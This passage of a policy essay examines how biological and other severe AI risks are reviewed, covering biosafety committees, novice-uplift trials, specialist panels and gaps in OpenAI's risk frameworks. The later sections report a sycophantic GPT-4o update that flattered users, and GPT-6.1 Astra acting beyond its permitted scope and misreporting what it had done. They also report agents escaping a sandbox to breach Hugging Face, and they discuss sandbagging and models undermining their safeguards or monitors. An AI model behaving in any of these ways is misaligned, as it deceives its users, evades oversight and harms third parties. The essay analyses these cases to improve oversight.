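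The number of models makes this more worrying. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The analysts examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail and found that 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. Of the tools the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

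These figures measure openness, which only roughly indicates how many developers use safeguards. A fully open model may have had dangerous data removed, as Evo 2 did, and a closed one may be protected only by a password. But if developers routinely reviewed their models and restricted the riskiest, the more dangerous tools should be harder to get, and the analysts found no sign of that.

### Whether committees should review models

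The case for extending institutional review to biology-only models starts with the experiments they replace, which committees often oversee. For example, scientists have traditionally had to grow a virus and experiment on it to learn which mutations help it infect a new host. Pannu and colleagues argue that AI may let people do such research faster and more cheaply, and that developers should draw on biologists' decades of work identifying which experiments are too dangerous. It is odd for an institution to review the experiments but ignore a model that gives the same results to anyone who downloads it.

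A committee would not always need elaborate tests, either. The Johns Hopkins Center recommends starting with a paper review of what a model is for and what went into it, without testing its outputs. Reviewers could then send the worrying models for testing. The Center would look first at models whose developers claim a dangerous ability, models trained on highly sensitive biological data, and models trained with more than 10²³ calculations. Rivera objects to the last criterion because a specialised model can be very capable without much computing power. The first two seem better suited to a committee, since biologists can judge a claim about viruses more easily than a count of calculations.

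None of these authors proposes simply assigning this review to biosafety committees. Rivera comes closest, recommending that the White House write a narrow definition of computational pathogen research and require review both before funding and before release. The July 2026 policy did not adopt this recommendation. Universities could act without waiting for a federal requirement, because NIH's draft expressly lets institutions give their committees duties beyond the policy's scope.

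One objection is that committee members may not know enough about machine learning. The draft asks for expertise in biological safety and containment, and sometimes in animals or ecology. A committee with that expertise might have approved Evo 2 because its training data contained no human viruses, without asking how easily someone could add them back. The government's new review body could have the same weakness. Its required fields of expertise include microbiology, law enforcement and cybersecurity but not machine learning, though it can add others. This is the easiest objection to answer, because a committee can appoint a member who trains models or hire a consultant. Finding enough of these people for hundreds of institutions would be harder.

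A deeper problem is that nobody can recall an open model. Much of a biosafety committee's work depends on being able to revise its decisions. It inspects approved projects, reviews them again after three years and can require stricter containment if something goes wrong. Rivera notes that anyone can copy an open model, alter it and run it privately, so the most robust protections are those that developers put in place before release. The committee's one real chance to object would therefore come before release. It would do better to meet the developers even earlier, when they choose the training data, because removing viral genomes from a finished model may mean retraining it.

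The committee would also have fewer options between approval and refusal. With a dangerous microbe, it can ask for a better laboratory. The nearest equivalent for a model is to let vetted people use it through a website while the files stay private, but Rivera thinks this would cost too much for the academic groups that build many of these tools. To give its committee this option, a university would probably have to pay for the service or share one with other universities.

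Many developers think committee review is out of proportion to the risks, which they consider small and poorly defined. They argue that a design harms nobody until someone makes it, which usually takes a lot of laboratory testing. Rivera accepts that this is true today but expects better models to reduce the amount of testing needed. Even so, holding a full committee meeting for each of a thousand tools would waste a lot of time. To avoid the same problem with laboratory work, NIH's draft would let one member approve low-risk classes of experiment on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid. One member could likewise clear a model that predicts the stability of industrial enzymes and leave the full committee to review models trained on human viruses.

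Better committees would still miss many developers, because NIH's rules bind only institutions that receive its money. Under the draft, one NIH grant would bring all of an institution's relevant laboratory research under the policy, including work that someone else pays for, but a company that takes no NIH money would only be encouraged to follow it. Developers in most of those 76 countries have even less reason to follow it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the United States has no single statute on biosafety and biosecurity, and its enforceable penalties cover only certain listed agents and toxins.

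For these developers, the more realistic check comes later, when someone orders DNA to build what a model has designed. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening of such orders, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In November the White House adopted a narrower requirement that recipients of federal life sciences funding buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. This screening can catch a dangerous order regardless of who built the model, provided the buyer has federal funding or the supplier screens everyone. But Chan and colleagues warn that screening has often compared orders with known dangerous sequences, and a biology-only model can design a sequence that does the same harm but looks quite different.

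## What specialist knowledge adds and where it can mislead

Biosafety committees consist largely of people who understand the experiments they review. The argument for giving an AI company's biological reviews to a similar panel of specialists has three premises:

1. Judging some dangers takes knowledge that generalists lack.
2. A general panel cannot get this knowledge by asking specialists for advice.
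3. Specialists can use their knowledge in a review without losing their independence.

A company would have little reason to set up a separate specialist panel if generalists could judge the evidence themselves or learn what they need from an adviser. If the only available specialists depend on the developer, their review might be better informed but less impartial.

### Test scores and laboratory work

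Biology is a good test of whether generalists can review AI systems without specialists, because written tests and laboratory trials have given very different impressions of AI models. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, about twice the experts' average. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55 to 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists. A reviewer who saw only these scores might think that a chatbot gives a novice a virologist's help at every step.

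In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that help carries over to a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group had only the internet. The other also had the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

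Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 per cent of those without it. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success or raised it substantially.

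The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence that the models were useless, which a statistician could point out without knowing any biology.

Other questions need a biologist, such as how closely the tasks resembled what an attacker would have to do. The researchers made the work easier than an attacker's by supplying the equipment and materials, simplifying some of the DNA work, and not asking anyone to join the steps into a single project. But unlike an attacker, participants couldn't ask anyone for help or study the tasks between sessions.

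A biologist can also investigate why people failed. In the AI group, 56 people had apparently requested the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 made the right product, which suggested a success rate of 21 per cent at the hands-on step. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and chats. They found that many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29).

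A better chatbot in the next release would change little if clumsiness was the main obstacle, but could change a lot if bad advice was. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes. Some of the people who used the wrong pieces would probably have failed anyway, so 41 per cent is the most optimistic figure. A generalist could have read the same notebooks, but would have had little reason to doubt the original count.

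Specialists also disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory experience gives. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, although diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which was better than the researchers had expected, but few people in either group completed the later tasks. A panel that consulted only one specialist might get a confident answer that another would reject.

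Novices gained far more from AI in a trial done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Those working with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of them.

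Both trials used models from about the same period, but one found an uplift of 4.16 in accuracy on written problems, and the other found an uplift of about 1.4 in success at laboratory work. Averaging the two would be meaningless because they measure different things. A reviewer has to know which steps in a threat model can be done on a computer and which need hands-on skill, and use the evidence that fits each step.

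A generalist can learn some of this from other fields. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial with 1,298 people (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) because models' nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams did not guarantee that they could help the public in practice. Anyone experienced in testing AI should therefore expect a gap between exam scores and useful help. A specialist is needed to estimate how large the gap is for a particular weapon, or to judge whether a new model has narrowed it.

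That judgment is especially important now because nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. They used either Reflection's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans. Reflection is only in the early stages of laboratory trials.

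Written tests of newer models still find serious mistakes. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA work, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 per cent. It tended to produce nearly correct plans with an error that an experienced biologist would routinely catch, and it rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. A reviewer without a biologist's experience could easily mistake a nearly correct plan for a working one and overestimate the danger.

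Laboratory trials will probably continue to lag behind releases. A researcher on the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The researcher proposes running such trials about every six months, with cheaper tests for the releases in between. So a panel will usually have laboratory evidence about older models and will have to judge how much has changed since.

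### Whether a general panel can simply ask for advice

A panel that needs specialist knowledge can consult specialists without making them members. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, may ask outside experts for their opinions. Whether consultation is enough depends partly on how well groups use information that only one person has.

Psychologists study this with an exercise called a hidden profile. Researchers give each member of a group some facts that everyone has and a few that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a poor option, so the group can identify the best one only if its members pool what they know.

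A release panel could face the same problem. Suppose all its members know that a chatbot scored below the biological threshold and refuses most dangerous requests. Only the biologist knows that the test left out the hardest laboratory step, and only the security specialist knows that the misuse monitors cannot read uploaded images. Each fact might seem minor alone, but together they suggest that someone could send the chatbot photographs of a failed experiment and get help that nobody has tested for and no monitor would catch.

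Groups often handle such exercises badly. Jarrett (2009) describes a meta-analysis that combined 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups, and found that groups spent most of their time discussing what everyone already knew. Donovan, in *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, notes the same tendency in groups whose members have different expertise. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, but their groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

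Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups that pooled more of their members' unique information tended to make better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. That is large for research of this kind, although some of it may arise because more capable groups both share more and decide better.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) blame too little pooling of information overall rather than a bias towards shared facts. They also found that groups sometimes missed the answer even when nothing had gone wrong in the discussion, so part of the cause is how individuals think. If they are right, giving the biologist more time to speak will not always be enough, because the others may hear a crucial fact and not change their minds.

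These findings give only limited support to the claim that a general panel can't get what it needs from advisers. The experiments studied people who were already in the group, so they are at least as much a reason for caution about putting one biologist on a mixed panel. A written opinion could work better than a seat, since it gives every reader the biologist's information. A panel of only biologists can have the same problem, because a virologist and an expert on aerosol dispersal also know different things.

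The experiments are also quite unlike a real review. Participants usually get their facts from the researchers and discuss them briefly, whereas a release panel may have weeks and can send a report back with questions. Reviewers' private knowledge is harder to pass on than the facts participants are given. A biologist may sense that a laboratory plan would fail but be unable to explain why to an engineer.

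Advice helps only if someone asks for it, a weakness these experiments don't test. If a panel of generalists had accepted that 56 novices chose the right DNA, the panel might never have sent the notebooks to a biologist who could correct it. A company can reduce this risk by requiring a specialist opinion whenever a model approaches a threshold, and by letting the adviser see all the evidence rather than answer a few chosen questions. With those two rules, a general panel could get most of the benefit of a specialist one without relying on generalists to notice what they don't understand.

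Someone also has to make sure the panel takes the opinion seriously. In Waddell's experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option, chose the best solution but had more personal conflict. Waddell cautions that the benefit may shrink when the crucial facts are harder to uncover. The conflict could be a problem for a panel that meets before every major release, since the same people have to keep working together.

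### Whether specialists can stay independent

Few people combine the right biological knowledge with experience of testing AI. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found that three of the four early studies they examined on whether chatbots could help plan a biological attack had involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Deloitte bought that firm in April 2024, and Deloitte's biosecurity staff later graded the plans in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. METR also says the main obstacle to more laboratory trials is a shortage of talent rather than money.

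With so few specialists, several pieces of evidence may share the same error. SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, tested ChatGPT agent before its release, contributed researchers to the computer-only trial and worked on the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. Its work may be excellent, and it challenged the accepted reading of the laboratory trial. But a panel that treated these as four independent opinions would be overconfident, because if SecureBio had misjudged which skills matter most to an attacker, the mistake could affect all four.

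Many specialists also have ties to developers. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised its publication. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the computer-only trial's first author, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing, credits and model access.

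These ties do not prove bias. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and wrote their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, so a funder would have found it hard to influence the result. An internal review rarely has such protections. Ties could also push findings in either direction. A specialist who hopes for more work from a developer may play down a danger, while one whose funding depends on public concern about biological weapons may exaggerate it. No published study seems to measure whether such ties change what reviewers of AI systems find.

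Generalists inside a company have ties to it too, usually stronger ones, since it pays their salaries and may have given them shares. Independence therefore depends more on who appoints reviewers and who can dismiss them than on what they know. But it is harder to protect on a specialist panel. A company can fairly easily replace a manager who has a conflict of interest, but the only other person who understands a particular hazard may work for a competitor.

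Secrecy makes bias harder to detect. Peppin and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving the number of participants or full details of the method. Outsiders then have to trust the specialists' conclusion. A company could partly make up for this by giving the full evidence to a second group of specialists with no financial connection to it, though such specialists may be hard to find.

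Specialists in a hazard may also know too little about AI to tell whether participants used a model well. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a problem. People who uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that the lack of images held anyone back. A panel needs someone who knows how to draw out a model's abilities as well as someone who understands viruses.

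### Forecasts by experts and generalists

Forecasts test specialists' judgment more directly, because a forecast can turn out to be wrong. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions.

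| | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who finished the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The differences were not statistically significant, and all the forecasts concerned a single trial. When Parry and colleagues resampled their data to see how much chance might matter, the order stayed the same more than 75 per cent of the time. This result is suggestive, but it is too weak a basis for a company to choose its reviewers.

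Oddly for specialists, the virologists made their largest error in predicting how novices would do without AI. They expected 30 per cent to succeed with the internet alone, a prediction that required no knowledge of AI. They seem to have misjudged how hard their own work is for a beginner, perhaps because they learned it long ago and with help. They also expected a smaller relative gain from AI than the generalist superforecasters did, about a third rather than a doubling.

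After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the forecasts moved closer together. Specialists and generalists can apparently learn from the same evidence. The revised median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026 was that 7 per cent of the AI group would finish. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that newer models avoid several of the old mistakes, and a new trial could show which is more accurate.

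Forecasts of disasters are harder to check. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than experts on biological risk did. The exception was natural disease, for which the superforecasters' median was 1 per cent and the experts' 0.85 per cent. The experts may know of dangers that the generalists overlook, or they may have gone into the field because they were already worried. The absence of a catastrophe since then is almost no evidence of which group was right, because both thought one unlikely in so short a time.

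Experts' estimates can also depend heavily on which evidence they consider. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Models now seem to have that ability. But the laboratory trial suggests that a model that does well on such a test may give novices less practical help than the experts assumed. A panel that adopted the higher figure because of the test score alone would be relying on a link between test scores and practical help that the trial has put in doubt.

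Superforecasters are not reliably better either. Parry and colleagues note that AI models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected, so generalists who rightly doubted the laboratory results could still be wrong about the next model. To find out whose judgment to trust, a developer could ask its specialists, its general panel and a few outside forecasters to write down separate predictions for people with and without the model before each uplift trial. Comparing these predictions with the results over several trials would show whether a reviewer tends to misjudge the model or the people using it.

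## Coverage: harms that no review owns

However good its reviewers are, a panel can only judge the dangers that reach it. A danger can escape review in three ways:

- The developer leaves the harm off the list of things that its panels review.
- The harm comes from two listed categories together, while each review considers only one of them.
- The harm happens before the review takes place.

OpenAI has published enough about its list and its mistakes to illustrate all three. It also has a general panel for severe risks, so its experience shows that a broad remit alone does not close these gaps.

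### Harms left off the list

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked four dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and model autonomy. Since version 2 in April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a danger only if it meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's policy:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable chain of causes leading from advanced AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
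- **Severe:** the harm could reach the framework's bar for severity.
- **Net new:** the same people could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI puts some dangers that fail these criteria on a research list, without capability thresholds.

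OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list in 2025. It did not consider them minor, but cited the secrecy around nuclear weapons and physical barriers such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about these weapons, and tests the refusals. But there is no nuclear threshold, so the Group cannot find that a model has crossed one.

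The requirement that a danger be measurable is the most debatable of the five, because a company's ability to test for a danger has little to do with how bad the danger is. Without tests, though, the Group would have to rely mostly on opinion. A research list is a reasonable compromise as long as the research makes progress. In May 2026, thirteen months after the move, OpenAI was still promising to develop threat models for nuclear and radiological risks.

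OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It found that persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm and argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions from society as a whole. It planned to rely instead on a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, on investigations of misuse, and on its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave.

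Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report objections to this change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, thought it was a mistake because chatbots were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change anonymously, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

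Persuasive ability is also not harmful in itself. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. A high score on a persuasion test would therefore be weak evidence that a model was likely to do harm.

Monitoring after release seems sensible for organised propaganda, because a campaign leaves traces across many accounts, which the company can close. It works less well when the chatbot manipulates ordinary users, since they aren't breaking any rules. OpenAI's Model Spec covers such manipulation, but a written rule makes little difference unless someone checks whether the model follows it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

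The table follows the list through three OpenAI documents.

| Danger | *Preparedness Framework*, 2023 | *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research list | Listed, but the higher CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
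| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with risk tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Outside the framework | Listed, without risk tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control, with risk tiers |
| Acting or replicating without human direction | Part of model autonomy | Research list | Part of loss of control, with exploratory tiers |

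The 2026 document seems to restore what OpenAI removed in 2025, but in it OpenAI estimates severity and probability only for the other three categories, not yet for manipulation. The document's definition of manipulation also centres on influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, so it would not obviously cover a chatbot that flatters a lonely person into a bad decision.

### The GPT-4o update

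Nine days after publishing the 2025 framework, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised that this could endanger users' mental health or encourage risky behaviour. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

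OpenAI had put the update through several checks. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a few users tried it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. For its most advanced models, it checked for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

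None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The cause would have been hard to spot in advance. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers users marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

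Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. But the testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users liked the model, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called this "the wrong call". The trial was poor evidence about sycophancy because people tend to like being flattered.

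The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It would also treat false statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and trial users were happy. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early.

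Keeping persuasion on the list of severe risks would probably not have prevented the mistake, because the framework addresses harm on a huge scale and normally covers a minor update only if the model's abilities have increased unexpectedly. Such a framework can therefore leave out models as well as harms. Goldman and Kahn note that in the same month OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

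### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did hold back a model because of how it behaved. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks but might carry on without asking the user's permission, and in some cases turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in describing what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations of these two faults.

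Tests for weapons risks would not detect some harmful faults in a model's ordinary work. A biological test, for example, measures whether a model *can* give dangerous help. A model could score zero on every biological question and still, when asked to tidy a company's customer records, delete the old ones without asking and report that it had archived them. The harm might be small each time, but a product with millions of users could repeat it very often.

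The decision involved a trade-off. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that a model should stay within its permitted scope but should not give up at every obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models. A panel that considered only scope could demand a model that asks permission at every step, so whoever reviews this behaviour has to consider usefulness too.

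As with GPT-4o, some results looked good and others bad, but this time OpenAI acted on the bad ones. That suggests its review of behaviour had improved, though the case was also easier. In 2025 the company had only a few testers' vague unease to weigh against good results, while in 2026 it had evaluations of the faults themselves. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had also given it a strong reason to be strict about models that exceed their authority. OpenAI promised in 2025 that it would stop a launch on its testers' unease alone, and this decision does not show that it would now do so.

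### Harms that cross two categories

Suppose a biology team finds that a new chatbot could help a novice make a pathogen. The team still clears it for release because the model refuses dangerous requests, monitors catch most misuse, only vetted people get fuller access, and security controls protect the model's files. The clearance depends on computer systems that the model could help someone defeat if it is good at hacking. An attacker might use it to take over a vetted researcher's account, or to steal the files and train the refusals away. If the model is misaligned, it might also interfere with the monitoring.

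In the earlier invented example, five people got past the refusals and monitoring caught four of them. If the model's hacking ability makes the monitoring useless, all five get help instead of one. The residual biological risk is then five times as high, even though the model knows no more biology than before.

Separate reviews could miss this because the biologists might not know that the model could evade the monitoring. The security specialists would know, but their job would be to estimate the damage from cyberattacks, and they might reasonably find that damage acceptable.

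OpenAI recognises this danger in its framework, which requires a model at the High level for cybersecurity to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use and safeguards against misuse before release.

Two related items on the research list are undermining safeguards and sandbagging. The first covers a model's ability and tendency to undermine its safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code. If testers discover such behaviour in a model that has reached the High level in any tracked area, the case for its safeguards must still hold. Sandbagging means that a model does worse on a test than it would in real use, so a biologist could interpret a low score correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the model's ability. OpenAI's answer is to draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper limit.

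OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. This saves a lot of work, but a report on biological safeguards could be sound for one model and wrong for its successor if the successor is a much better hacker. Someone has to notice that better hacking has weakened the biological report before anyone can ask for a new one. This is a current problem, since OpenAI has already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Staff would notice more easily if each biological report stated the level of hacking ability assumed for the model.

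Moderate abilities can also be dangerous in combination. A model might be too weak at hacking alone to cross the cyber threshold, but persuasive enough to talk employees into giving away their passwords. OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy, another item on the research list, includes such tricks. But OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a separate danger, so the Group could know a lot about a model's hacking ability and little about its ability to persuade.

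### Harms that come before the review

The Hugging Face incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model that it used only for internal research. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the model could really do, and was relying on a sandbox to contain it. AI agents running mainly on this model, with some on GPT-5.6 Sol, got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve the test. They did this between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). The agents copied some of Hugging Face's private code, but OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

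A review that begins when the test results arrive can't protect anyone from harm caused by the tests. Testing a model at its most capable gives better evidence, but it also makes an accident during testing more dangerous.

Biosafety committees avoid this difficulty by reviewing an experiment before it starts and deciding how much containment it needs. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no similar step, because it does not require the Safety Advisory Group to approve the conditions of a test.

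The framework also does not require testers to tell the Group when containment starts to fail. In May, agents had already used an internal system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. A panel that heard about such signs might have stopped the tests, but it might also have misread the signs, as the people closest to the tests did.

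OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments and on training runs for its most advanced models, which it considered its riskiest work, and the cyber evaluation fell into neither category. OpenAI concluded in its report on the incident that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe. Those safeguards might have helped, but OpenAI had not applied them to the evaluation.

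OpenAI has since brought some checks forward. It paused work in its research systems that let advanced models run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and assessed each piece before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This review is close to what a biosafety committee does. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. These changes caused significant costs and delays to its research.

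OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra an alignment evaluation that could block the model before internal use, and by November the company had described safety reviews before internal and external deployment. These measures fill much of the gap, but each applies to a particular stage or kind of work. For example, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the company's proposed guidelines for training do not cover deployment. OpenAI will have to check that every activity falls under at least one of its rules. Even a rule that covers an activity can fail, as in September, when an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during a training run and OpenAI stopped the run.

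### The case for a narrow remit

A panel asked to review every harm at every stage may examine none of them closely. If its members have 30 hours for each release, they can spend ten hours on each of three dangers, but only one hour on each of thirty. Everyday harms would also tend to take up more than their share of the time, because users complain every day about problems such as a chatbot's tone, but not about a catastrophe that has never happened.

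OpenAI gives a version of this argument for its high bar. It wants the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and it relies on its other safety work for lesser harms. That other work has many releases to cover, including five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and April 2025. Sending each update to a panel set up to consider pandemics would make little sense, because a virologist has no special ability to judge whether a chatbot is too agreeable.

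This argument holds only if the teams that study lesser harms also have a test or a formal opinion that can hold up a release, as the GPT-4o episode shows. OpenAI had other people working on such harms, including testers who thought the model felt off and researchers who studied emotional reliance. The testers' doubts reached the decision-makers, who gave more weight to users' approval. The researchers' work played no part in the launch process.

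OpenAI kept its list of severe risks unchanged and made bad behaviour a reason to block a launch, a remedy consistent with a narrow remit. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that this can work, because a fault unrelated to weapons was enough to stop a major release. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the Safety Advisory Group took part in that decision.

Dividing the work this way still leaves no team responsible for harms that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to AGORA, and the 2025 version provides for periodic reviews of its lists. Both are too slow for a problem that appears in the last week before a launch. A company could also let any tester send a concern to a named senior person, who would have to answer it in writing before the release. The main drawback would be false alarms, since testers probably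 sense something slightly off in many models that turn out to be fine. OpenAI has not published how often that happens, so it is hard to know how many launches such a rule would delay.

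## Consistency between reviews and ways to join their findings

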